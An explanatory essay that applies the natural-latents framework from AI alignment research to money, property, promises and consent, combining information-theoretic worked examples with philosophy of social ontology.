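# Money, property, promises and consent as natural latents of a society

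## What is a natural latent, and what is an institutional fact?

A natural latent is a quantity that an observer can work out from any one of several parts of the world, and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. Temperature is the usual example. A thermometer gives roughly the same reading in any corner of a room, and someone who knows that reading can learn nothing more about the air in one corner by examining the air in another. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, developed the idea to establish when separate minds that have learned about the same world in different ways can translate one another's concepts.

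Institutional facts hold only because people keep up a practice. Examples are that a certain piece of paper is money, that a field belongs to Ana, that Ben has promised her a lift, and that she has agreed to an operation. No chemical test of the paper would show that it is money, and people could stop treating it as money tomorrow, so it isn't obvious that such facts belong in the same category as temperature.

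Still, the two resemble each other. Suppose a traveller arrives in a town with no idea what its printed slips of paper are for. She sees the baker give a stranger a loaf in exchange for one. The slip might be a voucher, or the baker might collect them. Then a bus driver takes one from somebody else, and so does the dentist. By now she knows that the hardware shop will take them too, without going there. She has inferred a fact about the town, that the slips are money, from watching a few people, and she would have inferred the same fact from watching a different few.

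### Mediation and redundancy

"The slips are money here" is a latent variable, $\Lambda$, in the traveller's model of the town. She never observes it directly, but she uses it to explain what she does observe. The observables are the baker's conduct, $X_1$, and the driver's conduct, $X_2$. A latent is natural over a set of observables when it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation: given the latent, the observables are independent of one another. The baker and the driver behave alike, so watching one helps to predict the other. But if the traveller already knows that the slips are money, watching the baker adds nothing to her forecast about the driver. In symbols,

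$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

When this holds only approximately, the conditional mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ measures the error. It is the average number of bits that one observable still provides about the other to someone who already knows the latent.

The second condition, redundancy, requires each observable on its own to be enough to work out the latent. The measure here is conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about one variable for someone who knows another:

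$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = -\sum_{\lambda, x} P(\lambda, x)\,\log_2 P(\lambda \mid x).$$

It is zero if the baker's conduct determines $\Lambda$, and one bit if the baker's conduct leaves two values of $\Lambda$ equally likely. Redundancy holds when $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both zero, and approximately when both are small.

Suppose the traveller starts out at even odds on whether the slips are money. If they are, each trader accepts an offered slip 99 times in 100, occasionally refusing one as a suspected forgery. If they aren't, each accepts a slip once in 100 times, because someone likes the picture. The baker and the driver will then do the same thing about 98 times in 100. This strong correlation disappears given the latent (whether the slips are money), because the example assumes that nothing else connects the two traders. Real traders talk to each other, so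 they may well violate this assumption. Seeing what the baker does reduces the traveller's uncertainty about the latent from 1 bit to about 0.08. The latent is therefore natural over these two observables, satisfying mediation exactly and redundancy approximately.

Temperature is likewise a natural latent over gas in a closed container, provided the gas is divided into chunks that are large compared with a molecule and not too close together. Each chunk then gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the chunks are nearly independent given the temperature, because the chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles everything else they might have shared. A single molecule would give a poor estimate, since molecules at the same temperature move at very different speeds, and chunks that touch are correlated through collisions at their boundary.

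Whether a system has a natural latent can depend on how it is divided into parts. Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent if each flip is a separate part. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates, but it can't be recovered from one flip. Any variable that can be recovered from the first flip must be either a constant or, in effect, a copy of that flip, because the flip has only two outcomes. A constant doesn't mediate, because the flips are correlated. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, one head raises the chance of a second from one half to two thirds. A copy of the first flip can't be recovered from the second, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it.

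Suppose we now flip the same coin a thousand times and treat the first 500 flips as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Each batch gives the bias to within a couple of percentage points, and the batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is now a natural latent, to a reasonable precision. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same point with two batches of a thousand die rolls, and adds that the latent is then unique, in that any other variable that meets the conditions carries approximately the same information. Similarly, a week of one baker's sales in the town is hard to misread, even though a single sale may be a favour or a mistake.

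### Two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) explains why it matters whether a latent is natural. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observables but may have quite different variables inside their models. Bob's latent can be any variable that mediates. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his, so that someone who knew the value of his could compute the value of hers.

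Their first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with an error of at most $\epsilon_{med}$, and let $\Lambda'$ be redundant, so that $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$ are each at most $\epsilon_{red}$. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}.$$

With no errors, $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Given the value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything computed from $X_1$ alone is independent of anything computed from $X_2$ alone. We can compute $\Lambda'$ from either one, so given $\Lambda$ it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so $\Lambda'$ can take only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

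With errors, the same reasoning becomes bookkeeping. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ splits into a part that $X_2$ would remove and a part that would survive even then:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2, \Lambda).$$

The surviving part is at most $\epsilon_{red}$, because $X_2$ nearly fixes $\Lambda'$. $X_1$ also nearly fixes $\Lambda'$, so $X_2$ can give hardly more information about $\Lambda'$ than it gives about $X_1$. The other part is therefore at most $\epsilon_{med}$, plus a second $\epsilon_{red}$ because $X_1$ does not fix $\Lambda'$ exactly. The two parts sum to at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$, which is the bound.

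Suppose Alice's latent mediates. By the second theorem, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if it is also redundant, and therefore natural. The first theorem gives the "if". For the "only if", suppose Bob uses a copy of $X_1$ as his latent. This copy mediates because, once $X_1$ is known, nothing in it is left to vary with $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have copied $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant. The "only if" half also holds when there are small errors.

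Wentworth and Lorell work one case through in numbers. A coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each of two batches holds a thousand flips. One agent uses the bias as a latent. Another, Carol, cares only about whether heads or tails won the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about Carol's variable, nearly all of it from coins so close to fair that the majority could have gone either way. The bias mediates perfectly, so it must determine Carol's variable to within twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (The first batch leaves no doubt whatever, and counting the two redundancy errors separately brings the bound down to 0.058.)

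A second visitor to the town might have no concept of money and explain the traders' behaviour as reverence for the portrait on the slips. If this visitor makes the same predictions as the traveller, and "reverence" accounts for all the correlation between baker and driver, then knowing its value leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the slips are money, on the invented figures above. The visitor therefore has the traveller's concept under another name, perhaps mixed with other things.

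This strong result depends on strong premises. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions, and Bob's latent must leave no correlation unexplained. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or how to tell which of Bob's words goes with which part of the world.

The theorems above concern deterministic natural latents, which each observable (nearly) determines. Stochastic natural latents are a looser kind that may carry random noise of their own. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that little was lost by ignoring the looser kind, relying on a 2025 proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a fatal flaw in it. In August 2026 Lorell posted a new, machine-checked proof that a stochastic latent can be replaced by a deterministic one with at most 1771 times the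 total error. That bound has since been reduced to 96, and numerical searches suggest that the true factor is near 2.

### Practices and conventions

Anthropologists use the word "practice" broadly, for a way of doing something that people in a culture reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) gives the example of cooking, and counts the pans and sauces as part of it. For money and promises, a narrower sense is more useful, in which a practice is a pattern of behaviour and expectation that members of a group keep up partly because the others do. Someone can go on cooking the way her grandmother did after everyone else has stopped and still eat well, but she can't go on buying food with drachmas in Athens, because others no longer accept them. A practice's community is the group of people among whom it is in force, and how people behave outside that community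 may be no guide to the practice.

Some practices are conventions. David Lewis gave the standard analysis in *Convention* (1969). A regularity in a population's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The situation must be a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to achieve this. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

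Driving on the right is the standard example of a convention. Driving on the left would work just as well, but each driver keeps right because they expect the others to. People everywhere also eat, sleep and breathe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on convention notes that these are not conventions; people would breathe, for example, regardless of what others did.

Money fits Lewis's analysis fairly well. A trader takes slips because other traders will take them in turn, and shells or silver could have filled the same role. David Hume gave a similar account of promises in 1740, in which saying "I promise" creates an obligation because the community has a convention that words of that form do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records objections to Lewis's analysis, including that many social phenomena do not look like solutions to coordination problems and that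 his definition requires ordinary people to have a great deal of mutual knowledge. Consent is probably the hardest of the four to fit. A surgeon and a patient do coordinate, but the rule that the surgeon must ask first protects the patient, and it does not obviously depend on everyone wanting to do what the others do.

### "X counts as Y"

The other tradition starts from the facts themselves. In her short 1958 paper *On Brute Facts*, Elizabeth Anscombe considered a grocer who delivers potatoes that a customer has ordered and sends a bill. She argued that the customer's debt consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill, occurring in a society with the institution of buying and selling. Without that institution, the same movements of potatoes would not have amounted to a debt.

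In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle gave the rules of such institutions the form "X counts as Y in context C", which he built on in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). For example, a piece of paper that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C), and a line of stones counts as a border in a certain village. Being a Y is a status, and a status is useful because it lets a thing do what its physical make-up alone could not. A high wall physically keeps people out, but a line of stones keeps them out only if they recognise it as a border. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as any system of rules that a group collectively accepts and that allows its members to create facts of this kind.

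Barry Smith, debating with Searle in *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange*, objected that the formula doesn't fit most modern money, which has no X. Searle had offered the blip on a bank's computer disk as the physical thing that counts as money. Smith replied that the blip is only a record of the money, and that nobody can buy anything with a blip. Searle later conceded that no concrete object has the status of money in the electronic case. Money can therefore be an institutional fact even when there is no object that counts as money.

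Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala raised a different worry, that "counts as" rules are only shorthand for ordinary rules of conduct, such as "if the central bank issued it, accept it in payment". Searle, in *Status functions and institutional facts*, answered that theories of this kind do not address the rights and duties that come with a status. Whoever is right, an observer who only wants to predict who will accept what in payment could make the same forecasts with either version of the rule.

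A third disagreement matters more for natural latents. Lewis's conventions are regularities in behaviour, whereas Searle thinks an institutional fact depends on what people in the community collectively accept, which need not show up in their conduct. The observables are mostly what people do and write down, so if a community accepted a rule but never acted on it or recorded it, an observer could not infer the rule and redundancy would fail. This is unlikely to be a problem for money, because something nobody ever spent would hardly count as a currency. It is more likely to be a problem for a rule that people profess but seldom have occasion to use.

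### Rules and cases

"The slips are money here" is a rule-level fact, meaning a fact about what the community's practice is. It is easy to confuse with a case-level fact such as "this slip is money", which is about the standing of one thing or person under that practice. Money, property, promises and consent all have both levels.

| | Rule-level fact | Case-level fact |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Notes from the central bank settle debts in this country | The note in Ana's purse is money |
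| Property | A signed deed transfers land | This plot is Ana's |
| Promises | Saying "I promise" binds the speaker to the listener | Ben has promised to drive Ana to the airport on Friday |
| Consent | A patient's informed agreement permits a surgeon to operate | Ana has agreed to have her appendix out |

Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) draws a closely related distinction between what sets up a social category and what it takes to belong to it. He illustrates it with the book on property in Samuel Pufendorf's *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672). Pufendorf thought that property arises from tacit agreement, and that societies therefore differ in what they require of an owner. In some, an animal caught on another person's land belongs to whoever caught it, and in others it belongs to the landowner. So if a man catches a hare on someone else's land and carries it home, an observer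 needs to know the society's rule, as well as what the man did, to tell whether he is the hare's owner or a thief.

The two levels can also depend on people's attitudes in different ways. In a classification by Muhammad Ali Khalidi that Epstein discusses, the kind money exists only if people have attitudes towards it, but a particular banknote can be money without anyone having attitudes towards that note. A note that slid behind the press on the day it was printed, and that nobody has thought about since, is still money. But for someone to be prime minister, there has to be a practice of having prime ministers, and people have to regard that particular person as holding the office. Promises and acts of consent look closer to the prime minister than to the banknote, since each requires a particular person to say or do something to another.

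Courts sometimes have to establish what the rule is before they can apply it to a case. When Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people claimed title to their land on Mer Island, the state of Queensland replied that native title had never existed there. In 1992 the High Court of Australia considered the islanders' long-standing conduct. They built permanent structures along the coast, named and recognised villages, and followed settled customs about who was to live where. From this the court concluded that native title could exist, as Epstein recounts. It inferred a practice from many people's conduct, much as the traveller did with the slips.

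The distinction matters for natural latents because each level has its own observables. We can tell whether a particular animal is a dog from its bark, its fur or its genome, so the observables are features of that one animal. We can learn what dogs are like in general from any large batch of dogs, so there the observables are the batches. Similarly, every sale of land in a country is evidence about the rule that signed deeds transfer land, and any decent-sized batch of sales should reveal the rule. There is much less evidence about whether a particular plot is Ana's: the deed, an entry in a register, and the neighbour asking her before cutting the hedge. A concept can fit the definition of a natural latent well at one level and badly at the other. For example, everyone in town may know that promises bind, while only Ben and Ana know about the promise for Friday.

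## Why have laws been called natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a mostly non-technical post from March 2024, contains the most direct argument that a social practice can be a natural latent. The argument is a short passage on laws, and it answers a common objection to the broader idea of natural abstraction. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because the world they study favours it over the alternatives. Natural latents are an attempt to make that idea precise. Laws look like a counterexample because people choose them and could choose different ones, which makes it hard to see how the environment could determine the concept.

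### Building vehicles and relabelling them

The reply starts with a chart that plots every vehicle on the road as a dot, positioned by measurements such as length and weight. Minivans form one cluster and pickup trucks another. A manufacturer can build something in between, and if enough of these sell, the gap fills and the clusters change. So people can change which clusters exist, but they have to build vehicles to do it. Drawing a circle on the old chart around half the minivans and half the pickups doesn't move any dots, so the next person to look will see the same two clusters.

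The clusters also depend on what somebody chose to measure. If we plot the same vehicles by colour and year of manufacture, the minivans and pickups will be mixed together. The post argues that the exact choice of measurements shouldn't matter much as long as there are plenty of them. Its example is dogs, since sorting animals by genome picks out much the same dogs as sorting them by fur. One reader objected in the comments that we know to look at fur and genomes only because we already have the concept of a dog. A reply agreed that choosing the measurements is a separate problem, and said that the stability of clusters across many choices should solve it. The post also doesn't claim that there is a single correct clustering, because the standard algorithms can settle on more than one answer, though usually on one of a small number.

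### From agreement to a latent

Citizens largely agree on what the laws are, and police and courts enforce them fairly consistently. An observer could work out the laws by watching any decent-sized group of these people, so the laws satisfy the redundancy condition. The post concludes that any natural latent over such groups must include the laws. This follows from the first theorem above, because a natural latent is a mediator and a mediator determines every redundant variable.

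Suppose that aliens who build their models of the world out of natural latents are watching humans. Their models will include the laws. The aliens might try to persuade humans to adopt different laws, as humans themselves sometimes do. But if an alien only categorizes the same observations differently, the officers and judges will go on agreeing with one another exactly as before. An individual human can't change the laws just by believing they are different either, so a man who sincerely believes that shoplifting is legal will still be arrested for it.

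The strength of the argument depends on how consistently officials apply the rule. Suppose a visitor thinks a city is equally likely to ban or allow drinking in the street, and that a police officer and a magistrate each apply the true rule 19 times in 20. A single decision by either official leaves 0.29 bits of doubt about the rule. The theorem then guarantees only that a latent that mediates perfectly between the two decisions leaves at most 0.57 of the visitor's original 1 bit of doubt. With three decisions from each official instead of one, and independent mistakes, the bound falls to about 0.09 bits. So the argument is strong for rules that officials apply every day but weak for rules that come up once a decade.

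### What else is in the latent?

The post's conclusion about the aliens depends on a condition, given in parentheses, that a natural latent over these people exists. One might not exist, as with three flips of a biased coin, and then "any natural latent must include the laws" would be vacuously true. The post does not try to show that one exists. It explicitly sets the mediation condition aside, on the grounds that with something as abstract as law, independence usually holds only given many lower-level facts.

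Part of the argument survives without this assumption. The first theorem requires only that the aliens' latent mediates, and some mediator always exists, such as a complete record of what one group did. Any such latent determines the laws. This is a weak result, because a hard disk holding a year of footage from every courtroom in one city may well determine the laws too, and nobody would say the disk has a concept of law. A natural latent would be far more useful, because it is the smallest summary of one group that keeps everything relevant to the others.

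Even if a natural latent exists, the argument shows only that the laws are part of it. A natural latent also contains everything that an observer can learn from whichever typical part of the system they observe. Any thousand residents of Lyon reveal French traffic law, but they also reveal the French language, the metric system and the habit of going away in August. All of this is redundant across groups of French people, so a natural latent over those groups must contain all of it. An alien could therefore learn the natural latent without distinguishing the law from the grammar.

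We can narrow the bundle by taking some of it as known. The post allows for latents that are natural only given background information. For example, the position and orientation of a chair are a natural latent over its parts once we know its temperature and vibrations. Given the language and the calendar, what remains of the French bundle would be closer to the law. But someone has to choose the background, and if it includes the police training manual, there may be very little law left to find.

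It may also be hard to tell the law apart from similar concepts. Another reader of the post made this point about goodness. If "good" is a natural abstraction, then "seems good but is actually bad" is probably one too, and anyone looking for "good" inside a trained model has to separate the two. The law is similarly easy to confuse with whatever people can get away with. If the speed limit is 70 and the police never stop anyone doing less than 80, it is much easier to infer the 80 than the 70 from how drivers and police behave.

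### Green lines and cakes

A reader had a different complaint about the example that opens the post. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy of only the green ones, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because each picture contains all of them and, once you know them, Alice's purple lines give no information about Bob's. The reader pointed out that a completely arbitrary set of lines can therefore be a natural latent. They also doubted that the shared features of cakes, a category people made up, have anything important in common with heat, which spreads according to universal physical laws.

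Someone else replied that the arbitrary thing in the example is the pair of pictures. Nothing else in the world depends on them, so nobody has a reason to think about them or what they share. But suppose many artists copied Alice's green lines and founded a movement, Donald, Ethan and Frank each started a rival movement with different lines, and business owners came to prefer Alice's lines and programmers Donald's. A visitor could then learn something about a homeowner from the picture in the hallway, and the exact shape of the lines would be worth remembering. The same person conceded that there does seem to be a difference between cakes and heat, perhaps like the one between nouns and adjectives.

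This seems right as far as it goes, and it clearly applies to laws as well as to the art movements. Anyone who knows which side of the road a country drives on can predict what millions of drivers will do. But the reply relies on how much depends on the pattern, which isn't part of the definition of a natural latent. A tune that everyone in a country can hum meets the redundancy condition at least as well as the country's law of contract does. So the fact that a law belongs to a natural latent doesn't show that it matters.

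There are also many latents to choose from. Another comment observed that a set of grey three-legged dogs shares everything that dogs in general share, plus greyness and a missing leg, and that every other hand-picked set of dogs has its own composite latent. No system could learn them all, so some principle must determine which ones it learns. Wentworth and Lorell regard natural latents as a foundation for richer structures that would be closer to everyday human concepts, and the principle would presumably have to come from those structures.

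### Are kinds that depend on minds less real?

The worry about whether laws are natural is much older than the idea of natural latents. In the fifth century BCE, the Sophists debated whether law, justice and language are rooted in nature or in custom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Modern philosophers put the question in terms of kinds, categories such as water, tigers or money. Many have thought that money cannot be a natural kind, or even fully real, because it depends on what people think.

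Searle took a middle position. He called money ontologically subjective, meaning that it exists only because people have certain attitudes, but held that judgements about it can be epistemically objective, meaning that their truth does not depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging. If Ana has a ten-dollar bill in her purse, anyone who thinks it isn't one is mistaken. The argument about laws relies on much the same distinction, since people can change the laws by acting together but an observer can't change them by judging differently.

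Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, argues that Searle conceded too much and that dependence on minds is irrelevant to whether a kind is real. Nobody thinks tigers and larvae are less real because they depend on life. Polyethylene is a product of human ingenuity, and pains and beliefs depend on minds as much as anything could. In Khalidi's view, some social kinds fail to be natural kinds because a rule, not a cause, ties their properties together. The atomic number and mass number of lithium-7 give rise to its density and melting point. But if a legislature required every permanent resident to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, all permanent residents would be strong swimmers because of the rule, and sociologists would have no reason to research why. Permanent residency therefore fails the test, while money largely passes it, because causes limit what can serve as money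 (ice would be a poor choice in a warm country).

Many laws would fail it too, since a legislature can write more or less what it likes into them. They can be redundant all the same. The swimming rule would affect the decisions of every immigration office, and an observer could recover it from the files of any one of them. The definition of a natural latent concerns only correlations, whatever produced them, so "natural" means less here than it does in "natural kind". (Khalidi could add that the agreement between the offices does have an ordinary cause, which is that they all work from the same statute.)

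Ereshefsky (2019), in *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility*, proposes a more permissive test, which requires a classification to be defeasible, or open to revision, rather than independent of minds. The traveller's belief that the slips are money would probably pass, because she would have to think again if the hardware shop and the next few traders all refused them.

In *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, Mason (2020) makes the philosophical argument closest to the one about vehicles. People settle by convention whether anything is money, and whether it is gold coins, cowrie shells or printed bills, but not what it is to be money. If English speakers began to use the word "money" for whatever is yellow, the word would refer to a different kind, and the commonly used medium of exchange would be unchanged. Changing the word's meaning is like relabelling the chart, whereas switching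 from shells to coins is like building new vehicles. Mason goes through several ways in which a kind might depend on minds and finds none that would make it unreal. As she notes, this doesn't prove that social kinds are real, but only removes one reason for doubting it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the members of a society can be wrong about their own institutions. Thomasson argues in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) that institutional kinds depend on our beliefs in ways that rule out certain errors about them. Guala rejects this in a chapter of Gallotti and Michael's *Perspectives on Social Ontology and Social Cognition* (2014). People have believed that God appoints kings, and that gold in a vault backs their banknotes when it doesn't. During hyperinflation, they may still call the central bank's notes money while trading in cigarettes, and in Guala's view the cigarettes are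 then the money. He takes money to be a stable system of actions and expectations, in which the bank's stamp only helps people coordinate on which pieces of paper to accept. Vooys and Dick, in *Money and Mental Contents*, describe Searle and Guala as disagreeing over whether money is whatever people believe to be money or whatever acts like money.

An observer looking for natural latents could find either what people trade with or what they call money, depending on the observables. In Guala's hyperinflation example, the market stalls would all show that cigarettes are the medium of exchange, while questionnaires would show that people call the notes money. But if one observable is a stall and the other is a questionnaire, the observer may not be able to learn either fact from both, in which case neither fact is redundant. This problem doesn't arise in normal times, because people trade with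 what they call money.

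## What does it mean for a concept to be redundant only within a community?

An observer could learn French traffic law from a thousand residents of Lyon, but not from a thousand residents of Osaka. Institutional concepts can be inferred from many different people, provided they belong to the relevant community. A latent $\Lambda$ is redundant within a community if every observable $X_i$ from inside leaves little uncertainty about it, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$. It is redundant *only* within the community if an observable $X_j$ from outside also leaves about as much uncertainty as there was to begin with, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \approx H(\Lambda)$.

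### Two towns

Suppose two towns, Aston and Barford, each independently toss a fair coin to decide whether to use shells or beads as money. Every resident records one purchase. Given the town's choice, each record independently shows that choice with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1, because people occasionally barter or write down the wrong word. Let $C_A$ be Aston's choice and $C_B$ Barford's.

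Before we look at any records, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about $C_A$. If one Aston resident's record shows shells, the probability that Aston uses shells rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The uncertainty left is

$$H(C_A \mid \text{one record}) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

With nine records, each one that shows shells multiplies the odds on shells by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each one that shows beads divides them by 9. Only the margin matters. If the records split $9-m$ to $m$, the probability that the majority is wrong is $1/(1+9^{9-2m})$. Writing $P(m)$ for the probability of that split and $h(p)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, we get

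$$H(C_A \mid \text{nine records}) = \sum_{m=0}^{4} P(m)\, h\!\left(\frac{1}{1+9^{\,9-2m}}\right) \approx 0.0046 \text{ bits}.$$

Most of this comes from samples that split five to four. Only about one sample in 121 splits this way, but eight of its nine records cancel out, which returns the observer to 0.469 bits of uncertainty. These splits contribute about 0.0039 bits, and six-to-three splits contribute most of the rest.

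Because the two coin tosses are independent, the records of any number of Barford residents leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Aston's choice. So $C_A$ is redundant only within Aston, over groups of nine residents.

Anthropologists have used nearly the same model for decades. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) considered an ethnographer who knows neither the correct answers to a set of questions about a culture nor which informants are knowledgeable. They assumed that one answer key applies to everyone and that informants answer independently given the key. Each informant knows an answer with probability $D$ and otherwise guesses among $L$ options, and so is right with probability $D + (1-D)/L$. With two options and $D = 0.8$, this is 0.9, as in Aston. The key mediates between the informants by assumption, but the number of informants needed to recover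 it still has to be determined. In familiar domains, they got good results from as few as four.

Even within Aston, the town's choice is only an approximate natural latent. As *Natural Latents* explains, an exact natural latent requires the observables to obey some constraint with certainty and to be independent given its value. Aston's records obey no such constraint, because any combination of them is possible. About once in 560 tries, the majority in one group of nine will point to shells and the majority in another to beads.

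### No latent covers both towns

Take two separate groups of nine from Aston, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and two from Barford, $B_1$ and $B_2$. Suppose that some variable $\Lambda$ is redundant over all four. Then we can compute $\Lambda$ from $A_1$ alone and from $B_1$ alone. But $A_1$ and $B_1$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ is independent of itself and must be constant. A constant doesn't explain why $A_1$ and $A_2$ nearly always agree, so it doesn't mediate. The four groups therefore have no exact natural latent.

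Allowing small errors doesn't rescue it. Suppose that each group leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. $A_1$ and $B_1$ are already independent, so a constant mediates between them perfectly. Since a mediator determines any redundant variable, to within twice the redundancy error, $H(\Lambda) \le 2\epsilon$. A variable with so little entropy can account for at most $2\epsilon$ bits of what $A_1$ and $A_2$ have in common, and they have about 0.99 bits in common. Hence

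$$I(A_1; A_2 \mid \Lambda) \ge 0.99 - 2\epsilon.$$

If the redundancy error is small, the mediation error is nearly a whole bit.

The pair $(C_A, C_B)$ mediates between all four groups, because once both towns' choices are known, the only uncertainty left in the records comes from independent mistakes. However, no single group reveals the pair. A group from Aston leaves 0.0046 bits of uncertainty about Aston's choice and 1 bit about Barford's.

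This result depends on keeping the towns' records apart. Suppose a clerk makes up batches with nine residents of each town, labelled by address. Each batch then shows both towns' choices, so the pair of choices is a natural latent over the batches. If the clerk leaves off the addresses, a batch with nine shells and nine beads shows that the towns probably differ, but not which town uses which. The natural latent over unlabelled batches is the number of towns that use shells. That is a fact about the region, but if the number is one, it doesn't tell a shopper in Barford whether the shops there take beads.

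The answer also depends on which version of redundancy we use. An earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Natural Latents: The Math*, required only that an observer could still work out the latent after ignoring any one observable. The pair meets this weaker condition, because $A_2$ still reveals Aston's choice when $A_1$ is missing. The weaker condition gives worse error bounds, and Wentworth and Lorell have mostly moved to the stronger one.

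The weaker version also requires the latent to contain a lot of information. A reader of the post complained that a latent which makes individual humans independent of one another would have to describe every subgroup of humans, and that nobody wants this from the concept "human". Similarly, a latent for money that covered every town on earth would have to list which currency each town uses.

### Is there a practice at all?

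So far the observer has known that Aston has a convention, but not which one. A real traveller often doesn't know whether there is a convention at all. Suppose that with probability 1/2 Aston has none, and each resident picks shells or beads at random. Otherwise, the town has tossed its coin as before. The three possibilities are now no convention (probability 1/2), shells (1/4) and beads (1/4), so the observer's initial uncertainty is 1.5 bits.

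| Records seen | Shells or beads, if Aston is known to have a convention | None, shells or beads |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| 1 Aston resident | 0.469 | 1.23 |
| 9 Aston residents | 0.0046 | 0.39 |
| 25 Aston residents | about 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| Any number of Barford residents | 1 | 1.5 |

Nine residents were nearly enough to settle the original question, but they leave about 0.39 bits of uncertainty about this one. Of that, 0.387 bits concern whether a convention exists, and only 0.0023 bits concern which convention it is if one does. The second figure is half of 0.0046 because a convention exists only half the time.

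Suppose seven of the nine records show the same thing. In a town with a convention, a seven-to-two split with the town's choice in the majority occurs about 17% of the time, while in a town without one, seven-to-two splits in either direction occur about 14% of the time. So this sample raises the probability of a convention only from 50% to 55%. But if there is a convention, it is almost certainly the one that most of the records show.

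Knowing that a practice exists is different from knowing its content, and here the content is much easier to learn. An observer who is sure that the town has a convention will report the majority choice in a survey of nine people as the town's money, even if everybody chose at random, because such a survey always produces a majority.

Romney and colleagues guard against this by checking whether the informants' answers fit the model. For instance, the model implies that any two informants' answers should be positively correlated over the questions, apart from sampling noise. If the data violate the assumptions, either the questions don't concern a culturally defined domain, the informants don't share knowledge of it, or something else has gone wrong.

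### Redundancy given background information

One way to repair the definition for two towns is to ask for a latent that is natural only given some background information $Z$, like the chair's position given its vibrations. Both conditions stay the same except that $Z$ is known throughout:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda, Z) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda, Z)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda, Z), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i, Z) \le \epsilon.$$

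The observer needs to know which people belong to the same community. Knowing what Barford uses doesn't help the observer infer Aston's choice from Barford's residents, and 1 bit of uncertainty about that choice remains.

Let $\Lambda$ be "the local money", meaning the money of whichever town the observed groups come from. If a traveller knows that two groups of nine come from the same town, each group reveals the local money to within 0.0046 bits, and the groups are independent given it. She doesn't need to know which town it is. On this reading, "the local money" is a single concept whose value varies from place to place, like "the temperature in here".

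This is probably closest to how people use such concepts when they travel. A tourist in an unfamiliar country watches what a few people pay with at the airport café, rather than looking for a worldwide fact about money. She assumes that the taxi driver belongs to the same community as the people in the café. That assumption is the background information, and without it, seeing someone pay for a latte in kroner would give her no evidence that the driver accepts kroner.

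### Redundancy over chosen observables

The other repair is to keep all the observables but require each latent to be redundant only over a chosen subset of them. $C_A$ is then a natural latent over $\{A_1, A_2\}$, and $C_B$ over $\{B_1, B_2\}$, so no variable has to be readable from both towns.

The guarantee of translation still holds, because it needs only two observables. Suppose a foreign geographer has one big model of the region, whose latent accounts for all the correlation between the four groups. That latent must account for the correlation between $A_1$ and $A_2$, so it determines Aston's money to within twice 0.0046, or about 0.009 bits. It determines Barford's to the same precision. *Natural Latents: The Math* also proves a version of the theorem that allows for other "stuff in the world" besides the two observables. The latent must still make the two observables independent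 of each other, and the rest of the world must add no information about the redundant variable once either observable is known.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation includes this idea by attaching each latent to the subset of variables it helps to explain. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The staff keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible, whatever visitors ask.

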